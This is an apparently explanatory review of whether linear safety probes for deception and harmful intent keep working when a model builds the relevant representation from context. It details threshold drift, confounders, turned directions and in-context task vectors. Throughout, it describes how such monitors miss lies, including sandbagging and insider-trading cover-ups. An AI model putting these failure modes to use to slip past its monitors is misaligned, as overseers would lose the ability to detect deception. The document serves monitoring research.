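# Do safety probes still work when a language model builds the relevant representation from its context?

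## What a safety probe reads and what it needs in order to transfer

A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and scores it for a property that an overseer wants to catch, such as deception or harmful intent. Probes are appealing largely because they require little extra computation. The model already computes its internal state to answer, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic, which may be a single weighted sum. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes matched versions of Google's Gemini model prompted to do the same screening, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their results informed the probes that now screen Gemini's users for cyber misuse. A probe may also catch a lie that leaves no trace in the written reply.

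A developer trains a probe on one collection of texts and then needs it to transfer to another kind of text. This is difficult because language models build much of what a probe reads while they process the prompt, so the internal state that accompanies lying in a quiz may not resemble the one that accompanies lying to a manager about a stock trade. Whether the probe still works depends on which part of its reading the change in text affects.

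### Activations, context and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, the vector has 8,192 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers (eighty in that model), and each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. Most probes read activations, and an activation is the value of the residual stream at one token after one layer.

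Inside each layer, attention also carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at the word "yes" therefore depends on everything that came before it, including the question, the instructions, and the character the model has been told to play. In-context learning is the clearest case. The prompt "hot, cold; tall, short; wet," will lead a capable model to continue with "dry", without any change to its weights. Something in the activations must stand for "give the opposite", and researchers have found activations of this sort, called task vectors, that they can copy from one prompt into another. A system prompt that orders the model to lie also changes the activations through attention, as does a story that gives the model a motive for hiding something. In both cases, the model has to use the context to build whatever state accompanies the deception, at particular tokens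 and in particular layers.

Linear probes also assume that concepts lie along directions in a model's activations. One way to find a direction for truth is to record the activations for many true and many false statements at the same layer, average each group, and take the direction from one average to the other. If that direction separates new true statements from new false ones, truth varies along it, at least for statements of that kind. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) lists the main evidence. Earlier work found linear structure that separates true from false statements across several datasets, modelled honesty and emotion as directions, and showed that a single direction can mediate a model's refusals. Yoo and Skapars also question whether such a direction captures a stable concept or a correlation that holds only in some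 contexts. High accuracy doesn't settle this, because a probe can score well by detecting a surface feature that happens to correlate with the concept.

### Building a linear probe

To build a safety probe, researchers start with labelled texts, such as honest and deceptive replies. They run the model over each text and record its activations at one chosen layer, usually near the middle. A token rule specifies which positions to use, which can be every token of the reply, only the last one, or the token where the model answers a follow-up question.

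Next, fit the score. For an activation h the probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction, and w·h measures how far the activation lies along it. Logistic regression chooses w and b so that the score, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, comes as close as possible to the labels. A cruder method sets w to the difference between the two class averages and often does about as well. Where the token rule admits many tokens, the probe must also combine their scores into one, most simply by averaging.

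A probe's score raises an alarm only if it exceeds a chosen threshold. The usual way to set the threshold is to decide what share of false alarms to accept, then run the probe on harmless texts. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as a quantile, the score that a share α of the harmless calibration texts exceed, where α is the accepted false-positive rate. With 1,000 harmless replies and a rate of 1%, ten replies score above the threshold.

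Two kinds of metric describe how well a probe works, and confusing them causes problems. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a useless one. Below 0.5 the ranking is reversed, so for a deception probe, honest replies tend to score as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged) and the recall (the share of bad cases flagged) do. These two rates describe the performance an operator gets when using the probe.

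### A probe for strategic deception

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built the deception probe that much of the later work copies, corrects or attacks. One of their two training sets consists of instruction pairs. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt the probe in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, count 306 pairs. Each pair contains the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to speak as an honest person and once after an instruction to speak as a dishonest one. In a pair from Casademunt and colleagues' variant, the model has said in both cases that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, and only the user's instruction differs.

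This is an odd way to train a lie classifier, because neither text in the pair contains a lie and the researchers, not the model, supplied the words. But the two texts are identical at the tokens the probe reads, so any difference between their activations must have come from the earlier instruction through the model's own processing. The probe therefore learns from a representation that the model built from its context.

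The other training set uses role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes simple scenarios that give a character something definite to gain, from honesty in some cases and from a lie in others. The label records which of the two the model chose.

The tests used four settings, all more elaborate than simple factual statements. The first is a set of role-play scenarios that give the model an opportunity to lie. In the second, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to report honestly that it used inside information. The third is a follow-up that asks a model that has already hidden this to confirm that it did not use inside information. In the fourth, sandbagging, the model deliberately underperforms on some tasks and behaves normally on others. In the version that Yoo and Skapars used, each set holds between 151 and 1,000 replies,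 but a sizeable share (29 of the 151, 379 of the 1,000) were excluded because another model labelled them as ambiguous.

The probe transferred across such settings, reaching an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 (Jayabahu, 2026, *The Truth Was Never Gone*). A direction learned from recited facts ranked insider-trading cover-ups almost perfectly.

The probe's recall at a fixed threshold turned out to be less reliable than its ranking of replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of replies to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset would exceed it. Casademunt and colleagues repeated this with logistic regression at layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B and 1,000 Alpaca replies. On the role-play test they obtained an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7%, which they took to match the original. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the reported recall of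 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code took the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled from all the calibration replies, whereas the method as described first averages the scores within each reply and then takes the percentile of those averages. When they followed the described method, recall fell to 73.2%.

Accounts differ even on which tokens the probe trains on. Von Klinski and colleagues say it trains on every token of the statement except the last five, whereas Cooney and colleagues say it trains on the last five tokens of a statement already cut short. The difference matters because the signal is not equally strong at every token.

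Cooney and colleagues note that the original team called threshold selection highly unstable, with changes as small as the choice of layer producing large swings in recall. The team also found that the probe could respond to scenarios about deception, as distinct from deception by the model. One of its members, Bilal Chughtai, later co-wrote *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), which argues that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that without them no AUROC can be taken at face value. Cooney and colleagues found support for this concern when they surveyed seven families of open models that researchers had deliberately trained to lie or conceal. There was limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly contradict.

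### What has to stay the same

Training fixes a probe's token rule, direction and threshold. A simple model gives a fairly complete account of which features of the language model's activations must then stay the same in a new context for the probe to keep working.

Suppose the activations at the token the probe reads form two Gaussian clouds, one for honest replies and one for deceptive replies, each with standard deviation σ in every direction. A vector of length D runs from the honest centre to the deceptive one. The difference-of-means probe uses a unit vector w that points along this vector on the training data. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* that, with a threshold halfway between the centres, this probe assigns each case to the nearer centre, which is the best any classifier can do when two clouds of this shape are equally common.

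Now change the context. The vector between the centres keeps its length D, but it has turned by an angle θ away from w. The probe sees only what lies along w, so the average scores of the two classes now differ by D cos θ. The spread of the scores within each class is still σ, because the clouds are round. The separation in units of noise, which statisticians call d′, is therefore

d′ = (D/σ) cos θ.

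The AUROC follows in one more step. Draw one deceptive reply and one honest reply at random and subtract their scores. The difference has mean D cos θ, and since the variances of independent draws add, its standard deviation is σ√2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Take D/σ = 2, a respectable but imperfect signal. The last column of the table gives the recall if someone resets the threshold so that exactly 1% of honest replies exceed it.

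| Angle θ | d′ | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 60° | 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 120° | −1 | 0.24 | under 0.1% |

Small rotations lower the AUROC only slightly. It is still 0.89 at 30°, because the cosine falls slowly at first. The larger drop comes between 60° and 120°, where the same probe goes from useful to useless to reversed, even though the signal is equally strong throughout. At 120° the two classes are exactly as far apart as they were in training, and someone who knew to flip the sign of the probe's score would get an AUROC of 0.76. Even in the top row, where the AUROC is 0.92, the probe misses nearly two thirds of the lies when false alarms are strictly limited.

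The threshold can fail even when the direction hasn't turned. For example, θ might stay at zero while the new context shifts both clouds up by 1.5σ along w, perhaps because every conversation in it concerns secrets and money, whether or not anyone lies. The AUROC remains 0.92, because every comparison between a deceptive and an honest reply comes out as before. But the midpoint threshold, which used to sit 1σ above the honest centre, now sits half a σ below it, so the false-positive rate rises from 16% to 69%. A shift of the same size in the opposite direction cuts the false-positive rate to under 1%, which looks like an improvement, but recall drops from 84% to 31%. Only the component of a shift along w changes the probe's scores.

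A probe therefore transfers only if three conditions hold. The two classes must still differ by enough, relative to the noise, at the tokens the probe reads. The difference must point within a modest angle of the learned direction. Harmless cases must also keep the scores they had when the threshold was set. AUROC tests the first two conditions together but not the third.

The noise in real activations is not equal in every direction. Sadhu and colleagues report that the equal-variance assumption behind their own threshold fails, so they rely mainly on AUROC. When noise is unequal, σ in the formula becomes the spread of the scores along w, which can itself change with context. Doubling that spread lowers AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76, exactly as a 60° turn does, so a fall in AUROC is not enough to identify the cause. Refitting the probe on the new data helps distinguish the cases, because it recovers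 the loss if the direction has turned but recovers nothing if the noise has grown but is still equal in every direction.

### Where the reading can fail

A probe fails most simply when there is no signal at the token it reads. The model may not yet have computed the relevant fact, or may represent it at another position, and then D is zero and no choice of w will help. In Jayabahu's experiments with a game about a secret bit (a single 0 or 1), when the prompt stated the bit outright, a suitably trained probe ranked the trials perfectly from layer 4 of Gemma-2-9B onwards. When the model had to infer the bit, the same kind of probe stayed at chance through layer 16. A probe that reads too early a layer, or a token before the decisive one, can therefore give the same result as a probe on a model with nothing to detect.

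A turned direction is different because a better probe can still find the information. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on the role-play set, using the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and applied them to the other three deception settings. AUROC ranged from 0.606 to 0.874. Probes trained on the target settings themselves, but restricted to 100 dimensions taken from the role-play data, reached 0.869 to 0.950. So the role-play activations already spanned a space in which the other deceptions were separable, but the role-play probe had picked the wrong direction within it. On sandbagging, the hardest case, the role-play probe scored 0.606 and the restricted probe 0.869. By the formula above, these scores correspond to an angle of about 76°. This is only a rough estimate because real noise is uneven, but it gives a sense of the scale of the problem.

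Often the probe's direction was wrong from the start because the probe learned a confounder, a property that accompanied the label in the training data. The Gaussian model shows how this can look as if the representation had turned. Suppose lying moves the activation by σ along one direction, and being told to lie moves it by √3σ along another at right angles. In training the two always occur together, so their sum has length 2σ, the fitted w points along that sum, and the AUROC is 0.92. If every reply in the test set follows the same instruction, only the lying component still separates lies from honest replies. Most of that component is perpendicular to w, so the AUROC is 0.64. If the confounder instead accompanies the honest replies, the AUROC is 0.24. The representation of lying is the same in all three cases, and a probe aimed along it would have scored 0.76 in each.

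Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Lies* that many directions fit the data when there are fewer examples than dimensions, as with 306 sentence pairs in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the instruction-pair probe on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. The AUROC was 0.862 when the truthful answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. It fell to 0.438 when both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed the label. This change also made the true answers the ones that were unlikely and disobeyed the prompt, and the team's further tests suggest that the probe had been tracking obedience and likelihood to a considerable extent.

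Pooling can lose a signal that a probe detects at individual tokens. If a user buries one harmful request in a long document, the average over all tokens mostly reflects the rest of the document. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and they got better results from probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or windows instead of an overall average.

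The remaining problem is a misplaced threshold. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instruction pairs and tested it on 139 lies in which Llama 3.3 70B denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, having shown elsewhere that it does know. At layer 40 the AUROC was 0.936, but at the threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca replies, the probe caught none of the lies. The AUROC also deserves some suspicion, because scoring replies only by whether they contain a denial would give 0.916. The same recipe at layer 20 gave an AUROC of 0.109, so on identical text the threshold is misplaced at layer 40 and the direction is reversed at layer 20.

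Thresholds also drift the other way, towards more false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated a linear probe for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, on curated harmless instructions with a target false-positive rate of 5%. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, the rate for the Llama-2 model was 19.8%. If the scores were Gaussian, a shift of only 0.8σ would produce that increase. Recalibrating on real traffic brought the rate back towards the target, but it also revealed kinds of attack that the detectors rarely caught, even though they ranked them well against harmless prompts. Sadhu and colleagues, who look for violations of written rules, obtained a mean AUROC of 0.728 on collections held out completely, against 0.849 with calibration on each collection's own data. The direction transferred tolerably, but a threshold carried over from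 other domains and meant to catch 95% of violations produced false-positive rates of 77 to 94%.

These failures can occur together. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes for harmful requests reached an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At its original threshold, each probe flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Choosing new thresholds on matched pairs still left an error of 0.23 to 0.33, because changing the threshold does not change how a probe ranks the requests.

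## How a model builds a task representation from its prompt

In October 2023 two research groups isolated the activations that represent a task such as "give the opposite", copied them into prompts without examples, and got models to perform the task. Copying is a stricter test than probing because a successful copy shows that the model will act on the activation, not just that a classifier can read the task from it.

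### Copying a task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts in which an arrow joins each word to its answer. To test antonyms, they gave the model several pairs such as "happy → sad", followed by a dummy word and a final arrow, and recorded the activation at that arrow after some layer L. The dummy word was different from the word they would test, so the recorded activation could not contain the test word's answer. They then gave the model a second prompt consisting only of the test word and an arrow. At layer L, they replaced the arrow's activation with the recorded one and ran the remaining layers. If the model then produces the opposite of the test word, the recorded activation, which they called a task vector, must encode the task.

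The table gives their accuracies for LLaMA 13B, an early open model from Meta, on five of the 18 tasks.

| Task | No examples | Copied task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of a word | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| Capital of a country | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Past tense of a verb | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |

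Across all the tasks and seven models, with the copied vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they reached with real examples. Copying worked best at an intermediate layer, which is also where most safety probes read activations.

The vector works even when the second prompt contains examples of a different task. Hendel and colleagues tested this by pasting task vectors into such prompts. With examples that turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, the model normally got 96% right. After they pasted in a vector for the "-ing" form, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. On two other pairs of tasks, the model followed the pasted vector 77% and 78% of the time. At that token and layer, then, the model relies mainly on the vector and largely ignores the examples in the prompt.

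Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the same kind of information back to the components that deliver it. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, parallel units that each move their own selection of information from earlier tokens to later ones. The team recorded every head's average output at the last token of prompts for a given task. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that its examples no longer showed any consistent relation, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its recorded average. The effect of a head is

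effect = P(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer, without the replacement)

averaged over tasks and prompts. Only a handful of heads had much effect. In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, the team took the top ten, and the sum of their average outputs for a task is what they call its function vector.

Adding a function vector to the last token of a bare query raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only the queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vectors also worked in prompt formats other than the one they came from. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 67.7% of the time.

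The ten heads attended mostly to the answers in the examples, which suggests that each example contributes to the vector and the heads add up these contributions at the last token. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) formally conjecture that the task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt.

### The colon before the answer

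Both groups took their vectors from the last token of the prompt, so they did not show whether a model represents the task in this form throughout the prompt or only at the end. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They used Google's open Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the work on three Qwen3 models from Alibaba. In their prompts, each query follows "Q:" and each answer follows "A:" on a new line, so the last token before the answer is a colon. The 14 simple tasks include opposites, capitals, translation, picking the last of five words, and counting the colours in a list of three words.

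For each task, they used 50 development queries to choose the best layer. They then recorded the activation at the last colon after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 examples and pasted it onto the colon of a query without examples. On 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors recorded after more examples restored more accuracy, roughly in step with the gain the model itself got from more examples in its prompt. The vector at a single token therefore accumulates evidence from the whole prompt.

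Copying a vector failed when the model had to count the colours or fruits in a list. All three Gemma models counted better as the number of examples increased, but even with 32 examples the copied vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. In Qwen3, copying also failed for the counting tasks, for translation into French and for picking the first of five words. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, which it may spread over several tokens or layers, or that pasting in one vector cannot restart such a process. Either way, a model can perform a task well without any single activation that carries the task to a new prompt.

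They then copied activations from the other tokens that recur in every example ("Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A"). They pasted each activation onto the matching token of the bare query, searching for the best layer again each time. In most tasks, accuracy stayed close to zero however many examples came before the copied token. The team attributes the few partial successes mostly to tasks where the answer can begin with the same token as the query. The transferable representation is largely present at the colon after "A", where the model needs it to produce the answer, absent over the next question, and present again at the next answer.

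Li and colleagues also trained linear decoders to identify which of the 14 tasks was under way from a single activation. They used 100 activations per task at each layer and position, and held out a quarter for testing. Chance accuracy would be about 7%, but the decoders were almost perfect at all the format tokens, including those where copying had no effect. Vocabulary could explain part of this success, since prompts about capitals contain different words from prompts about fruit, but accuracy remained high on nine list tasks that share their vocabulary, such as reversing a list or shifting it by one place. Neither the task identity signal nor the transferable representation appears before the model has seen at least one complete example. After that, the task identity signal persists throughout the prompt, while the transferable representation repeatedly appears and disappears.

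The two partly overlap. The team trained a task classifier only on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the other format tokens, then applied it to the colon before the answer. It was right every time on the simple tasks and 75 to 81% of the time on a group of harder list tasks, where guessing would be right at most 6% of the time. So the signal that identifies the task points in similar directions at different tokens. The researchers could also partly restore a task by pasting activations from the colon after "Q" onto the final colon instead of their original position. This means some of the information needed for the task is already present at the earlier colon, where it normally has no such effect.

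The vector at the colon often covers only part of the task. In one mixed task, the model reads "upper, Greece, artists" and has to answer "lower, Athens, artistes", which takes an antonym, a capital and a translation. Vectors from the colon restored the first answer and almost nothing after it. To find the rest, Li and colleagues pasted activations onto the commas in the model's answer. Activations from the colon gave accuracy below 0.5% on the next item in every model. Activations from the matching comma in a prompt with examples gave 20 to 46% on the next item, and less than 2% on any item after that. The model seems to form its representation of each subtask when it reaches that subtask, though the modest accuracies suggest that part of the representation lies elsewhere.

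Even the representation of a single task depends on its context. The vector for antonyms on their own differs recognisably from the vector for antonyms as the first step in a chain, although both produce the same answer. As the number of examples increased, the vectors tended to get shorter in Gemma 3, but they got longer in some Qwen3 models. The weighted sum in a linear probe grows in proportion to the length of the activation, so the amount of preceding text could move a probe's scores relative to its threshold even if the direction stayed the same.

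These results all come from replacing one activation at one layer, and Li and colleagues caution that their conclusions apply only to this method. When they used function vectors instead, they found the same pattern in Qwen3, but in Gemma 3 they could not get function vectors to restore tasks at all.

### Perfect probes at positions the model can do without

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found an even larger gap between reading a task from Llama-3.2-3B's activations and intervening on them. They used eight tasks with five examples each, including putting a word in capitals, writing a word twice, doubling a number and judging sentiment. A classifier that assigns each activation to the task with the nearest average activation identified the task with 100% accuracy at the last token of the last example from layer 4 onwards, but with at most 83% accuracy at the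 first token of the query.

They then took the average activation at one of these positions from prompts for one task and put it into prompts containing examples of another. This didn't make the model switch tasks in any of the 28 layers. Setting the activation at the last example token to zero in a middle layer didn't reduce accuracy either, even though a probe can identify the task perfectly from that position.

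Replacing many positions at once had a large effect for some tasks. At layer 8, Cheng and Zhang overwrote all the example tokens in word-doubling prompts with activations from capitalisation prompts, and the model capitalised the word in 96% of 50 trials. Overwriting only the answers in the examples gave 94%, and overwriting only the inputs gave 0%. Nearly all the answer tokens had to be replaced together. On three pairs of tasks that transferred well, replacing ten of the roughly 19 answer tokens gave 10%, while replacing all of them gave 90%. The information in the answers is redundant, so the model can continue with the original task when only a few of them are replaced.

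The 96% is close to the best case. The average over all 56 ordered pairs of tasks was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Some pairs could hardly have succeeded, since a word cannot be doubled like a number. But nothing transferred even between capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop at the end, which are almost the same task. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the answer tokens encode a template for the output more than an abstract rule. Most of their comparisons use only ten test inputs per pair, so the differences between individual pairs are uncertain.

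The zero for single positions is compatible with the task vector results because the experiments concern different tokens. Cheng and Zhang tested the last example token, the separator after it and the first token of the query, whereas Hendel and colleagues and Li and colleagues copied activations from the token immediately before the answer. Adding noise at the last example token never disrupted the task, while noise at the first query token in the first half of the network removed between 53 and 100% of the accuracy. Evidence about the task is at first spread across the examples, with much redundancy. The model then gathers it at the query and at the token before the answer, where a single vector can determine which task the model performs.

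### The same concept in a different format

If the vectors that drive behaviour encode templates, they should change when the format of a question changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) examined seven relations, such as antonym, synonym and cause and effect, in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. The prompts were open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, or multiple-choice. Format affected the function vectors more than the concept did. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, whereas in Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

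To look for a representation that stays stable, they ranked attention heads in a second way. For each head, they compared its outputs for every pair of prompts and measured how well the similarities tracked whether the two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. They call the sum of the top-ranked heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads lie in similar layers to the ones that make up function vectors, but they are mostly different heads, with at most one appearing in the top ten of both rankings.

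The two kinds of vector also have different effects when researchers add them to the model's activations. In one test, the prompt's examples mixed antonyms with translations into French, and the last word was "salty". Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation. The antonym function vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts raised the probability of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket. Concept vectors from all three formats raised the probability of "sweet", by 35 to 54 points. But across the experiments, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format, and they had little effect in prompts without examples.

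Todd and colleagues called function vectors robust, and this holds within the range they tested, which covered natural sentences and open-ended prompts with varied separators and prefixes. Multiple choice is a bigger change, because the correct output becomes a letter or a bracket instead of a word. This creates a trade-off for safety probes, because the information that most strongly influences the model's output is tied to the format, while the information that survives a change of format has less influence.

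### Word meanings rebuilt from context

Context can also change how a model represents ordinary words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid. They generated a random walk that moved from a word to one of its neighbours at each step, and gave the resulting list of words to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's only information about the grid was the order of the words in the list.

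At regular points, the researchers averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and projected the averages onto the two directions in which they varied most. After a short walk, the projections showed no grid. After a long enough walk, they formed the grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, the projections formed a ring. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were still close together, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but at layer 26 they lay on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had put them.

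To measure this without relying on pictures, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It fell as the walk lengthened and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. A model that merely remembered which words it had seen would have improved along a different curve.

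A strong prior meaning persists when a model builds a new representation from its prompt. Models already represent weekday names on a ring in their usual order. When Park and colleagues used prompts that placed the names on a new ring in a scrambled order, the old ring still occupied the two main directions of variation, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model nonetheless followed the new order. A probe trained on ordinary text could therefore still detect the old order accurately while the model's answers followed the new one. Directions for truth also change with context.

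A model can also build a representation and then fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated the experiment with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. They call a representation deployable if it plays a causal role in the model's response to a given context, and inert if a classifier can decode it but it plays no such role. In one condition, they prefilled the random walk as the start of the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, they put the walk in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, a few formatting tokens later. The grid formed about equally well in the activations in both conditions, but the models predicted valid words reliably only in the prefilled condition.

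In a harder task, the prompt followed the walk with a few examples of a rule, such as "give the word two rows below", and then asked about a new word. The open models reached at most about 40% on a four-by-four grid. Some of them exceeded 75% when the prompt spelled out each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues also tested reasoning models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which did better with words arranged along a line but failed on grids. In the open models, they measured the Dirichlet energy of the same words in the examples of the rule and found that the grid was represented less faithfully there than in the walk. So a structure that a model builds from context at one occurrence of a word may be weaker at a later occurrence in the same prompt.

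Different kinds of context also change the geometry of a model's activations in different ways. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) treated the activations at successive tokens as points on a path and measured the angle of the turn at each step. In Gemma 2 27B, longer walks on a grid of words led to straighter paths in the middle layers. Across five context lengths, the straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid next words. The same happened when each cell of the grid stood for a group of four related words, even for transitions the model had never seen but could infer.

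Question-and-answer prompts did not follow this pattern. As examples of countries and capitals accumulated, the path grew straighter over the repeated line break and "A:", but did not change consistently over the answers. In a set of riddles, the path became less straight over the answer, although it became straighter over other parts of the prompt. These results are correlational, because Hosseini and colleagues did not alter the geometry to see whether behaviour changed. They still suggest that context can affect activations differently in different parts of one prompt, so findings from walks through a grid may not hold at the token before an answer.

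### Decodable and used information in a safety probe

One of these studies directly measured whether a linear classifier transfers when a model has built the relevant information from its context. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models a guessing game in which they chose left or right for each of four invented words. After each choice, the prompt reported the reward. A hidden rule flipped at unannounced points, reversing the correct choice for every word. A model that infers the flip can change its choices for all four words after one mistake, instead of relearning each word separately.

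Zeng and Wang trained a linear decoder to read the current rule from activations for some of the words and tested it on the others. Its accuracy was 0.85 in sessions where the model's choices showed that it had inferred the flip and 0.75 in the remaining sessions (chance was 0.5). The decoder therefore transferred better across words when the model acted on the rule, but it still performed well above chance when the model's choices gave no evidence of using the rule. Zeng and Wang also trained models to represent the rule along a more consistent direction across situations, without training them on the game as text. The share of sessions in which the models inferred the flip rose from 16% to 43%, which is evidence that a consistent direction helps them do so.

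In Li and colleagues' experiments, the task could be read at nearly every format token, and a classifier trained on some of these tokens worked on others. This is encouraging for safety probes, which may not have to rely only on the token before the answer. If the same were true of deception, a probe could detect it before the false word appears and could combine evidence from many tokens.

The drawback is that the probe may then detect something other than what the model acts on. The instruction pairs of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, for example, contain no lies. Their honest and dishonest classes may instead differ in something like a task identity signal, roughly "this is a conversation in which someone is supposed to be dishonest". A probe that detects this signal works as long as the instruction and the lie occur together. It could wrongly flag a model that answers truthfully despite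 the instruction, and miss one that lies without being instructed to. We would expect such a probe to show the sharp drop that von Klinski and colleagues measured once both true and false answers followed the same character prompt, though the drop doesn't prove this explanation.

A monitor can arguably detect deception from a signal that the model never uses, as long as the signal reliably accompanies deception. The results on formats support this argument, because the concept vectors of Opiełka and colleagues held up better across formats than function vectors, which had more control over the output. A developer who selected only causally important directions could therefore end up with a probe that works in one format and fails in another. But if the model does not use a signal, nothing ensures that the signal will still accompany deception when the context changes, and only tests in new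 contexts can show whether it does.

It is also hard to show that a model does not use a signal. Cheng and Zhang saw no effect when they erased the last example token, but replacing all the answer tokens together showed that the model does use the information in the examples. Similarly, researchers who remove a suspected deception signal from one token might wrongly conclude that the model does not use it if the model keeps copies elsewhere.

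All these experiments use simple material, such as single words, short lists, grids and invented rules, and most tasks have one correct answer that a program can check. None of them tests deception or harmful intent. A lie in a long conversation may depend on a motive from an early message, on what the other person believes and on several sentences of preparation. It may also have no token that corresponds to the colon before an answer. If deception behaves like the antonym task, the representation that drives it should be strongest just before the false words and weak between them. If it behaves more like counting, there may be no single token that holds enough of the representation to reproduce the deception elsewhere, even where a classifier can still detect it.

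## Which tokens carry the signal, and when a probe learns words instead

Chat models wrap each user message in a template, fixed tokens that mark where the message ends and the reply begins. A probe for harmful requests can read the last token of the message or the last token of the template, which is often only a few tokens later. The model has processed the whole request by both positions, but they can still carry different information, much as a task vector is present at the colon before an answer and absent from the tokens of the next question.

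### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at the next

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared these two positions in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggests that the refusal forms at those tokens. Because models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, the team tested this idea on harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They checked whether the activations for these exceptions looked more like those for refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones.

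At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, so an accepted harmful request looked like an accepted harmless one. The team took a harmfulness direction from the last request token and a refusal direction from the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, an angle of about 84°.

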